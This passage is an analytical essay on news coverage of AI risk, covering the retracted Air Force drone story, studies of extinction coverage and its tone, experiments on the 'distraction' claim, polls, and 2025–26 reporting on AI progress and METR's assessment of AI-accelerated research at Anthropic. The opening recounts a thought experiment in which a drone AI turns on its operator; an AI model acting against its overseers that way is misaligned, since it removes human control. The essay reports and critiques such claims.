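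On 2 June the society added a note to its report in which Hamilton said that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment", he said, though he still considered the outcome plausible. Fox News changed its headline to "Air Force pushes back on claim that military AI drone sim killed operator" and quoted the Air Force's explanation that his remarks "were taken out of context and were meant to be anecdotal". Hamilton's explanation that he misspoke is more convincing, because the Air Force's is hard to reconcile with his phrase "We trained the system", which sounds like a report of something that happened.

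PC Gamer changed its headline to say that the drone had "never turned on its masters after all". The liberal site Daily Kos reproduced the society's note but kept the headline *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* ("frags" is soldiers' slang for killing one's own officer).

The journalists had better grounds for this story than *The Sun* had for its 2017 story about Facebook's chatbots, because a senior officer had apparently described a test and a professional society had published his account. But their headlines still presented a thought experiment about what a program might do under certain assumptions as evidence that a particular program had done it.

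### How common the warnings were

The largest count suggests that these stories did not dominate the news about AI. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos collected 42,853 English-language articles that news sites in 27 countries had published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to find the 16,312 articles that reported at least one harm or risk from AI. The model then summarised each harm in a sentence and assigned it to a category.

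About half of these 16,312 articles mentioned a risk to society, such as lost jobs or political deception. A third mentioned legal matters and rights, including privacy and discrimination. Cognitive risks such as over-reliance on AI appeared in 14.2 percent, and unsafe content such as sexual deepfakes in 8.3 percent. Existential risk, a category that included loss of control, appeared in 7.2 percent, or about 1,180 articles, which is one in 36 of the whole collection. Only environmental damage was mentioned less often, at 1.9 percent.

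The true share among articles about AI was probably somewhat higher than one in 36, because the search terms included "virtual reality" and "weapons system" and must have brought in some irrelevant articles. The figures are averages over 34 months, and Allaham and colleagues give no monthly breakdown, so such stories may well have been much more common in May and June 2023. The figures also give an item on a minor website the same weight as a *Time* cover story.

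The ranking depends heavily on how the researchers defined their categories. "Societal risks" combines economic harm, deception, political misuse and several other harms. Before the harms were grouped, two of the researchers sorted 1,060 summaries by hand into 30 narrower kinds, and existential risk ranked eighth.

GPT-4o also made mistakes. In the hand-sorted sample, it found 95 percent of the 38 existential risks, but a quarter of the summaries it put in that category didn't belong there, so its total was about 48. If it overcounted at a similar rate in the full collection, the 7.2 percent figure should be nearer 6 percent. The instructions printed in the paper's appendix also define "existential threats" as inequalities in access to AI, apparently because somebody pasted in the wrong definition. If the model received that text, it must have relied mostly on the category's name.

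Other choices lowered the count, because the model could assign each harm to only one category and the researchers' examples of societal risk include "a loss of control over the financial system". Even so, the errors would have to be enormous for extinction to be the main subject of AI coverage.

### Why studies of tone disagree

Researchers who studied headlines found more alarming coverage. The Reuters Institute describes early research showing that British headlines about generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images) swung between promises to solve social problems and warnings of "imminent and systemic dangers". By contrast, Xian and colleagues found mostly neutral to positive coverage in a 2024 preprint covering 24,827 articles on generative AI from around the world. Business stories were the most favourable, and stories about regulation and security were the least.

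Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues reviewed 30 studies of AI in the news. According to the Reuters Institute, they found that most of the studies reported "largely positive evaluations and economic framing" and a strong increase in the number of stories. This is the broadest evidence of positive coverage, but the review came out in 2023, so most of the news in those studies predates ChatGPT and offers little evidence of how the media covered the extinction warnings.

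These findings can all be correct. Suppose a newspaper runs a story headlined "AI could wipe out humanity, experts warn". The story explains the warning in three paragraphs, quotes two sceptics and devotes the rest of its length to new medical uses and a company's growth. A researcher who codes headlines will record a danger. A program that averages the tone of every sentence may rate the article neutral or even positive. Allaham and colleagues' method would record an existential risk, however brief the mention.

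The results also depend on which articles a study includes. A search that includes company news will find more enthusiasm than one limited to regulation. Allaham and colleagues analysed only articles that reported harm, so their percentages can't show whether AI coverage as a whole was positive. In their full collection, GPT-4o found a harm in 38 percent of the articles.

*Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)* (Paluch, 2026) used word lists to score 14,752 articles from 14 American outlets. The emotional tone became slightly more negative, while language about the future became more positive. A single score for "positive" or "negative" coverage would hide both changes, since a reporter can write grimly about current chatbots and hopefully about future medicine.

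Paluch found no reliable overall shift in tone after the release of ChatGPT. But he compared only the month before the release with the month after, so his comparison ended well before the Bing column and the open letters. He also searched for the exact phrase "artificial intelligence", which would miss articles that mentioned only ChatGPT.

### Differences between countries and political camps

In the 27-country study, existential risk appeared most often in Europe and the Middle East, in 9 percent of the articles that reported harm, compared with 6.7 percent in North America. African outlets mentioned it least. The label "Europe" is misleading, because 87 percent of the articles collected there came from Britain and Ireland. Europe's figure may be higher partly because the British government took up the subject early. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted an international summit on AI safety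 in November 2023.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same team, compares six countries in more detail over the same period, sorting harms into seven categories from a database kept at MIT. South African outlets wrote most about economic and environmental harm, which appeared in 45 percent of their articles. British and Australian outlets wrote most about criminals, propagandists and other people misusing AI.

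This second study has no separate category for extinction, which falls under the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, as do unreliable chatbots. This category ranked fourth of seven in the United States, Britain and Israel, fifth in South Africa, and sixth in India and Australia. It appeared in 20 percent of the American articles, but not all of those articles necessarily discussed extinction.

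Mentions of existential risk also varied by political leaning. Across the 27 countries, right-leaning outlets mentioned it in 9.1 percent of their articles on harm, and left-leaning outlets in 6.8 percent. The figure for right-leaning outlets in Australia and New Zealand was much higher, at 23.1 percent, but it comes from a tiny sample, equivalent to three articles out of thirteen.

In the six-country study, the researchers compared American outlets by leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check:

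| Risk mentioned | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Economic and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Misuse by malicious people | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

The right-leaning outlets wrote more about discrimination than the left-leaning ones, but often meant something different by it. They complained that chatbots were biased against conservatives and that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founders as people of colour. The left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage programs that discriminated against applicants of colour and on a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match.

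Stories about the safety of AI systems showed a similar split. In the examples that Allaham and colleagues give, left-leaning outlets wrote about weak guardrails and right-leaning ones about extinction and loss of control, but they did not count how often each theme occurred. Consistent with this split, Paluch found that in the month after ChatGPT's release, the tone of coverage changed more favourably in left-leaning and centrist outlets than in right-leaning ones.

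These comparisons mostly leave out the country's largest news organisations. The researchers' "left" group includes *Slate*, *Vox* and *Mashable*, and their "right" group includes Hot Air, NewsBusters and the Daily Caller. They put *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* in a separate left-of-centre group, and Fox Business in a right-of-centre one. They could collect only articles that were free to read online. Neither study covers television.

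### Comparisons with nuclear weapons and climate change

João Magalhães and Rik Smit read AI coverage from June 2020 to September 2023 in *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and Brazil's *Folha de S.Paulo*. According to *Less hype, more drama*, the University of Manchester's summary of their article, all three papers commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or to the effects of climate change. The summary gives no figures for how often they did so.

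Magalhães and Smit concluded that the newspapers had done more than hype AI. Reporters showed governments, companies, experts and citizens struggling over the technology and left the outcome open, but they treated its arrival as unavoidable. The researchers call this pattern "open-ended technological inevitability". Magalhães thought the newspapers should have given more space to people who wanted to resist the technology.

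Comparing AI to nuclear weapons doesn't fit well with the claim that AI development is inevitable, because governments have limited the spread of nuclear weapons by treaty. The pause letter, one of the year's most widely reported documents, had made a similar argument, citing human cloning as a technology that society had stopped.

Some politicians took up the warnings. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the phrase "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023 (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026). In California, the Center for AI Safety helped draft a bill that would have required developers to test their most powerful models for catastrophic risks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

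## What warnings in the news do to readers' beliefs

In 2023, as politicians began to repeat the phrase "risk of extinction from AI", several researchers complained that such warnings drew attention away from harm AI was already doing. This complaint, the distraction claim, is partly about how such warnings affect readers' thinking, which experiments can test.

### The distraction claim

The argument starts from the fact that public attention is limited. A newspaper has one front page, a legislative committee has only so many afternoons, and most readers give the news a few minutes a day. Stories about extinction have an advantage in competing for this attention because no other outcome could be worse. They displace stories about, for example, a man whom police arrested after a false face match, companies that track their staff, or clerks who lost their jobs to a chatbot. The people in these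 stories often have few other ways to be heard. If voters stop thinking about them, legislators feel less pressure to protect them. This could happen without anyone planning it, even if the danger of extinction were real.

Early critics differed in whose attention they worried about. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, made a general appeal in May to "focus our attention on problems of today". Nature's June editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, was more concerned with power. It argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encouraged countries to race each other, which helped technology companies attract investment and resist regulation. It said this image also let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. In August, Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s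 Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, by the researcher Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender, accused companies' laboratories of publishing reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios".

The claim returned in September 2026, when a researcher's resignation from Anthropic set off a new wave of stories about extinction. Natasha Lennard (2026) called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms" in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept on 14 September. She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines.

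Philip Ball's *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), published in The New World the same day, was kinder to the people giving the warnings, many of whom he thought sincere. Ball cited science policy expert Jack Stilgoe's point that claims about extinction can obscure present dangers, whether or not anyone intends them to. The dangers Ball listed included fraud and deepfakes. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) repeated the complaint two days later.

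Lennard's point about timing also counts against her, because if people in both parties were increasingly angry about data centres after three years of extinction warnings, the warnings hadn't done much to distract them. She could reply that the warnings had become less frequent for much of that time. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* described a public that had moved on to using AI for work, school and planning birthday parties.

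Some versions of the claim also assume too much about causes. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) discusses one in which talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then distract people from current harm. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the investment made more people afraid.

### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, directly tested the claim that warnings about existential risk from AI distract people from its immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and nobody took part twice. They published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract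 from its immediate harms*.

In each experiment, one group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about AI's present harms, a third about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that only the topic would differ between the groups that read them.

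Participants then rated several possible effects of AI. In February they rated how capable AI was of causing each one. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this combined two questions, so in May they asked separately how likely each effect was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In June they asked all three questions.

The extinction headlines did make people more worried about extinction. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June. If the distraction claim were right about individual readers, the same headlines should have lowered the ratings of present harms. The changes were:

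| Rating of present harms | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Five of the six changes are in the opposite direction to the one the distraction claim predicts, although only the first is statistically reliable. The exception, a drop of 0.42 in May, had a p-value of 0.051 after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests, just above the usual 5 percent threshold. They adjusted because they had registered 69 predictions in advance, and with that many tests about three or four would be expected to pass the threshold even if the headlines had no effect.

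The larger June experiment didn't reproduce this result, which is a better reason to doubt it than such a narrow miss. Hoes and Gilardi's p-value for June implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so the true change in that experiment probably lay between a drop of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4. Half the people in the May sample were British, which might explain some of the difference. A simple average of the two experiments gives a drop of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale.

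Given these results, a few headlines about extinction are very unlikely to cause a large, immediate drop in readers' concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. In June, even people who had just read about extinction thought present harms were more likely than a catastrophe.

The experiments are less informative about how stories compete for readers' limited attention, because people can give every danger the highest rating on a questionnaire but can't read every story. Hoes and Gilardi also compared people who read about extinction with people who read nothing. On a front page, however, the extinction story may replace one about police surveillance, which the reader then never sees.

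They didn't study editors or legislators either. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts the finding about individuals but leaves open what it means for funding, expertise and regulation. To find out, researchers would have to count things like hearings, grants and bills before and after a wave of warnings.

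Legislators can also resist distraction once warned of it. A committee of Britain's House of Lords concluded that exaggerated fears about human existence must not divert policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. In the news, there was little sign that existential risk crowded out other harms over the whole period from 2022 to 2024, when it appeared in about 7 percent of the articles that reported harm from AI.

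### Whole articles

Longer texts can have larger effects. In May 2024 another team of researchers surveyed 3,165 Americans for an experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025. Everybody read a one-sentence definition of AI, and the control group read nothing else. A second group also read a mock news article of about 400 words, "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All", which promised better diagnoses, more efficient jobs, safer streets and personalised teaching. A third group also read an article, equally long, about the risks in the same areas, which warned, for example, that students might no longer learn to write.

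The researchers measured opinions on seven-point scales and compared each group with the control group:

| Opinion | After the benefits article | After the risks article |
|---|---|---|
| AI will improve jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| The benefits of AI outweigh the risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for further development | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| The federal government should regulate AI | no clear change | +0.21 |

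The two middle rows are identical in the published text, which may be a copying error. Even without one of them, the risks article clearly had more effect than the benefits article. It also reduced trust in science by 0.22 points and made people more likely to agree that, before releasing more AI, scientists should understand all the problems that might arise. The benefits article changed neither opinion.

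There are several reasons to be careful with these numbers. Each article combined many arguments, so nobody can tell which ones worked, and neither article was mainly about extinction. Outside an experiment, people often come across both sides rather than just one. The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, which could not affect the control group because it had no article to read. This left 1,330 people in the control group but only 829 and 877 in the two article groups. If the groups started out equal in size, more than a third of the readers were removed, and those who remained were probably more patient than the control group.

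In an earlier experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, support for developing AI was 55 percent among participants who read a single sentence saying it might "spell the end of humanity", 59 percent among those who read a hopeful sentence, and 58 percent among those who read neither. Pictures of menacing robots from films made no difference.

Good news about AI may influence readers more on some topics than on others. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative information about AI's effects on the environment. The positive information reduced support for regulation, whereas the general article about AI's benefits had not.

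### Warnings about losing control

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing stories about a loss of control. Between January and May 2026, they had 97 Americans read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks, and asked for their views before and after. After reading, participants had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. Their views on whether AI would replace human workers hardly changed.

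The result on loss of control itself was inconclusive. Hou and colleagues asked, for instance, whether people might become unable to turn off advanced AI systems. But they used different questions on this topic before and after the reading, and 97 people may have been too few to show a modest change. They also compared these readers only with their own earlier answers, not with participants who read other articles, so some of the shifts in other views could have come from repeating the survey or guessing what the researchers hoped to find.

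Ball objected to reports that an OpenAI model had "gone rogue", because such language makes a program sound like a criminal and draws attention away from the company's responsibility. In the main part of their study, which bears on this complaint, Hou and colleagues gave 718 other people explanatory articles about AI in either humanlike or plain wording. One version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think", while the other referred to the mechanisms behind them. The wording made little or no difference to whom readers held responsible for harm. But these were calm explainers, and a story about an actual escape might affect readers differently.

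The largest shift came after a talk and discussion at Harvard in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares 89 attendees' answers from before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that unrestrained AI development would end in extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent. Of the attendees who knew little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20 percent of self-described experts lowered their estimates and none raised them.

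These people chose to spend an evening on the topic of human extinction, so they don't represent the average newspaper reader well. The difference between newcomers and experts is more useful, because most people who see a headline about extinction know much less about AI than experts do and may be easier to persuade.

None of these researchers showed people a television report, and all of them measured opinions during the same session or event. The experiments therefore can't show whether a change in opinion lasts a week, or whether many frightening stories have more effect than one. Hou and colleagues suggest that small effects might build up with repetition, but the effects might equally wear off as readers get used to the subject.

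### What pollsters asked

Polls cover a longer period, but few pollsters have repeated a question in the same words. Our World in Data says comparable long-run figures on attitudes to AI are rare.

One of the exceptions is YouGov's question about whether AI will end the human race. In April 2023, 46 percent of Americans said they were very or somewhat concerned that it would. The figure was 43 percent in November, and by December 2024 it was 36 percent, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*. A fall of ten points is too large to be sampling error. Perhaps worry declined as warnings in the news became less frequent, but by then many more people had also used a chatbot and found it harmless.

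The figures from September 2026 look far higher. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, published *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) on the 16th. The same day, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent were concerned about a possible threat to human survival.

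The 36 percent and 73 percent figures should not be read as a trend, because the pollsters asked different questions. A person can see a risk without fearing it, or be concerned about something she thinks is unlikely. In an early June poll of 3,008 registered voters, reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), only 27 percent called extinction *likely*.

Only 6 percent of those voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Agenda-setting concerns this kind of opinion, about how important an issue is. The title's "don't care" overstates the result, though, since a voter may put the cost of living and health care first and still care about AI.

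Americans also continued to worry about less dramatic dangers. Quinnipiac's respondents were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* covers technology in general. In that poll, 84 percent were concerned about misinformation, 83 percent about privacy and 76 percent about government surveillance, but only 41 percent about a technology ending the human race. This order matches what Hoes and Gilardi found, although a single poll can't show whether concern about surveillance would have been higher without the extinction stories.

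People worried about jobs throughout this period. In March 2024, 57 percent told YouGov that AI would reduce the number of jobs, and in March 2026 about 70 percent told a different pollster, Quinnipiac University Poll, much the same. In May, CBS News (2026) found that majorities of both younger and older Americans expected fewer jobs. People have been less worried about their own work. In YouGov's December 2024 survey, 72 percent were not concerned about losing their job or some of their hours to AI.

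A slight majority in Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll said AI was advancing faster than they had expected. By September, Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

### Why the timing does not settle the cause

To say how much a wave of coverage changed opinion, a researcher has to compare two numbers:

$$\text{effect of coverage} = Y_{\text{observed}} - Y_{\text{without the coverage}}$$

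Pollsters can measure what people think, but not what they would have thought if the same events had happened and reporters had written less about them. Using last year's poll as a substitute assumes that opinion would not have changed since then with less coverage.

American support for developing AI began falling well over a year before the headlines of September 2026. For *Support for AI Development*, the sociologist Jason Jones (2024) has asked 11 American adults a day whether they support the further development of AI, collecting 8,551 answers by the end of May 2026. On a scale from −3 to +3, average support rose by about 0.4 points a year until April 2025, then fell by about one point a year. It averaged 0.46 in the last 30 days of the data, which is still slightly favourable. Gallup (2026) also found that attitudes became less favourable in 2026 after two years of improvement, especially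 among young adults.

Jones predicted in June that support would be almost exactly zero in December if the trend continued. A result near zero would therefore not be evidence that the autumn's coverage had changed anything. Only a much lower result would suggest an additional cause.

Even when fear rises alongside coverage, the coverage might not be the cause. Events such as layoffs or a security failure can frighten people directly and also give reporters something to write about. Editors may print more warnings because readers are already anxious and click on them. Some people see warnings outside the news. The resignation post that started the September wave drew more than 110 million views on X, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Pollsters are also more likely to ask about extinction while it is in the news, so they have few figures from quieter months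 for comparison.

The effect of personal experience is especially hard to separate from the effect of news. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares surveys from before and after the boom. The share of answers rejecting AI as "not acceptable at all" for particular decisions rose from 24 to 30 percent. Between the two surveys, people read a great deal about AI and many also started using it, so the comparison can't separate the two influences.

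Among Jones's respondents, the odds that a person's explanation mentioned water or electricity rose by a factor of about six and a half each year. These complaints about what AI uses now became more common while support was falling. Extinction stories had evidently not stopped people from thinking about them, and some of the fall in support may have had little to do with fears of extinction.

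## Reporting on the speed of progress and white-collar jobs, 2025 and 2026

As American support for AI fell in 2025, reporters told two stories about how fast the technology was improving. One was that AI was advancing faster than governments, schools and employers could adapt. The other was that progress had stalled and investors had inflated a bubble. Each story drew on accurate reports about a single product, company or survey, which headline writers then generalized to AI as a whole.

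### A scenario for 2027 and a forecast about office jobs

On 3 April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about a fictional company called OpenBrain. Its AI systems do more and more of its research, and by the end of 2027 they are far more capable than people. In one ending the AI wipes out humanity, and in the other the company slows down and people stay in charge.

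Kevin Roose, who had written the Bing column, covered the scenario in *The New York Times* the same day and quoted a critic who saw no scientific evidence for it. In May *The New Yorker* discussed it alongside an essay by two Princeton computer scientists, who expected AI to take decades to change the economy. Readers of either article could see that experts disagreed. The uncertainty about the year in the title was harder to convey. Kokotajlo thought 2027 the most likely year, but he considered a later date more likely than not, and some of his co-authors expected a longer wait. In January 2026, after he had moved his estimate to around 2030, *The Guardian* ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The headline made the scenario sound like a failed prediction, although 2027 was still a year away.

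The endings attracted most of the attention, but the early chapters were easier to check. In those chapters, OpenBrain improves its algorithms 50 percent faster in early 2026 than it could have without AI assistants, and three times as fast by January 2027.

On 28 May 2025, Axios published an interview with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, under the headline "Behind the Curtain: A white-collar bloodbath". Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push American unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. Unlike many of the warnings of the 1960s, his forecast included figures and a time range.

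The two halves of the forecast fit together only at the low end. About 100 million Americans work in offices, sales and the professions. If a fifth of those jobs count as entry-level, losing half of them would put ten million people out of work. About seven million were already unemployed in a labour force of 170 million, so the rate would be

$$\frac{7 + 10}{170} = 10\%$$

Unemployment of 20 percent would require another 17 million people to lose their jobs, many of them experienced workers or people outside offices altogether.

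Other executives soon made broader claims. In July *The Wall Street Journal* quoted Jim Farley, the head of Ford, as saying that AI would replace "literally half of all white-collar workers" in the United States. Unlike Amodei, Farley said that this would happen, not just that it could, and he neither limited his claim to entry-level jobs nor gave a deadline.

### August 2025: a disappointing product and a 95 percent failure rate

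OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had compared using it to talking to an expert with a doctorate. Users posted maps it had drawn with the names of American states misspelled, and many wanted the previous model back. OpenAI's launch presentation included a chart whose bars didn't match their numbers. On 12 August *The New Yorker* published "What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?", an essay by the computer scientist Cal Newport.

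The disappointment was real news about a product, but complaints from users are weak evidence about the pace of a whole field. Better evidence was available on the day of the release. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person needs) that the model completes half the time. It put GPT-5 at 2 hours and 17 minutes. OpenAI's o3, released less than four months earlier, had managed about an hour and a half. If horizons grow exponentially, the doubling time $d$ is

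$$d = \frac{\Delta t}{\log_2(H_2/H_1)} = \frac{3.7}{\log_2(137/90)} \approx 6 \text{ months}$$

METR had found that the length of tasks AI models could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so GPT-5 was close to the trend. METR's estimates for single models have wide margins of error, and its tasks are mostly in software. Still, there was no sign of a stall in the figures. GPT-5 seemed like a small step partly because people compared it with the latest of several improved models OpenAI had released since GPT-4.

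Eleven days after the launch, *Fortune* ran the headline "MIT report: 95% of generative AI pilots at companies are failing". Shares in several AI companies fell the next day, and many reporters linked the fall to the study and to Altman's remark that investors were overexcited about AI.

The study, *The GenAI Divide*, came from a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology called NANDA. The researchers had interviewed people at 52 organisations, collected questionnaires from 153 senior managers at conferences and reviewed some 300 AI projects that companies had made public. They reported how far organisations had got with two kinds of tool:

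| | Investigated | Ran a pilot | Used successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbots such as ChatGPT | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Tools built for a particular task | 60% | 20% | 5% |

The 95 percent covers every organisation outside the table's bottom right-hand cell, including the 40 percent that never looked into a task-specific tool and another 40 percent that looked but never ran a pilot. Among those that ran one, a quarter succeeded (5 of the remaining 20 percent), compared with four-fifths for general chatbots. A pilot counted as successful if users or executives described a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, so the figure is based on their opinions rather than on financial accounts.

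The researchers were also at fault, since they wrote that 95 percent of organisations were getting no return. They also reported that employees at more than 90 percent of the companies used personal chatbot accounts for work, which suggests the technology was of some use. A narrower version of the headline is accurate, because few companies had earned a return on custom AI tools by mid-2025. This is weak evidence of how good the models were, and even weaker evidence of how quickly they were improving. Whether investors had paid too much is a separate question, because shares in a technology can be overpriced while the technology advances.

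That November OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) said that most of the world still thought of AI as "chatbots and better search". The company had an obvious interest in correcting that impression, but some of its customers agreed. Willison (2026), the developer who had copied out the drone story, wrote in January that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic felt like "an inflection point", because they could suddenly solve many harder coding problems. Programmers who used the models every day had noticed a change that the August headlines gave readers no reason to expect.

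Epoch AI, a research group, tested more formally whether the pace of progress had changed. It fitted several curves, including a straight line and one that steepens, to past results on four measures of AI ability, then compared how well each curve predicted data not used in the fitting. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

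### The mathematical results of 2026

The clearest answer to Newport's question came from mathematics, though an early claim was false. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice-president wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It had found solutions that other people had already published. The mathematician who kept the list of problems called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation".

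Seven months later an internal OpenAI model did settle a famous Erdős problem by disproving his 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. In July a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable showed that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that anybody with the right training could check the counterexample very quickly. OpenAI also announced results on long-standing open problems in geometry, cryptography and complexity theory.

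These results refute headlines saying that progress has stalled. They are unusually good evidence because a proof is right or wrong regardless of who announces it. They are weaker evidence about office work, where there is seldom a proof to check and much of the job is finding out what somebody wants.

### Whether AI was speeding up its own development

Fast progress does not by itself show that AI is building better AI. Anthropic's model Mythos Preview made an unusually large jump, but the company said the gains it could identify came from "human research, not AI assistance", as quoted in Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. Company insiders also described the pace inconsistently. In 2026 The Decoder reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, found recent progress surprisingly slow but promised big leaps. Kahn's (2026) *Fortune* article, *OpenAI details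 how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that by September Pachocki was describing the dangers of acceleration and hoping that the industry would slow down.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November 2026, gave outsiders their best look at the question. A small team had spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

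This judgment was based on an index that combines many benchmark scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on the index had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this gap might exist because Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later speed-up, or because its rivals tuned their models more closely to the tests.

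METR's guess was that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Taken with the 1.9, that implies that help from AI had raised the pace to about

$$1 + 0.8 \times (1.9 - 1) \approx 1.7$$

times the old rate. *AI 2027* had imagined 1.5 for early 2026 and 3 for January 2027. The comparison is loose, because the scenario measured progress in algorithms and METR measured test scores, and 1.7 in the autumn is well short of a path to 3 by January. But it is close enough to make the mocking of the scenario in early 2026 look premature.

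Readers could not check METR's conclusion because Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", but added in a private version of the same report that the speedup might plausibly have passed that mark. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Journalists who accurately reported the August wording left their readers with too low an impression of the speedup.

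*Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Scripps News, 2026), an Associated Press story that a television station in Tallahassee, Florida, put on its website, came out the same day as METR's assessment. Its headline correctly named Anthropic, but its summary line misreported faster improvement on well-specified tasks as the development of AI systems about twice as quickly as a year before, and left out the uncertainty. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gave readers of a technology newsletter nearly all the caveats, including the figure of 1.4, but its headline referred to AI teams in general, although METR had visited only one company.

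In October the technology site Decrypt reported that Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind attributed one new model's unusually high score to more computing power and investment. Decrypt's headline began "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet", which made one company's result sound true of AI in general.

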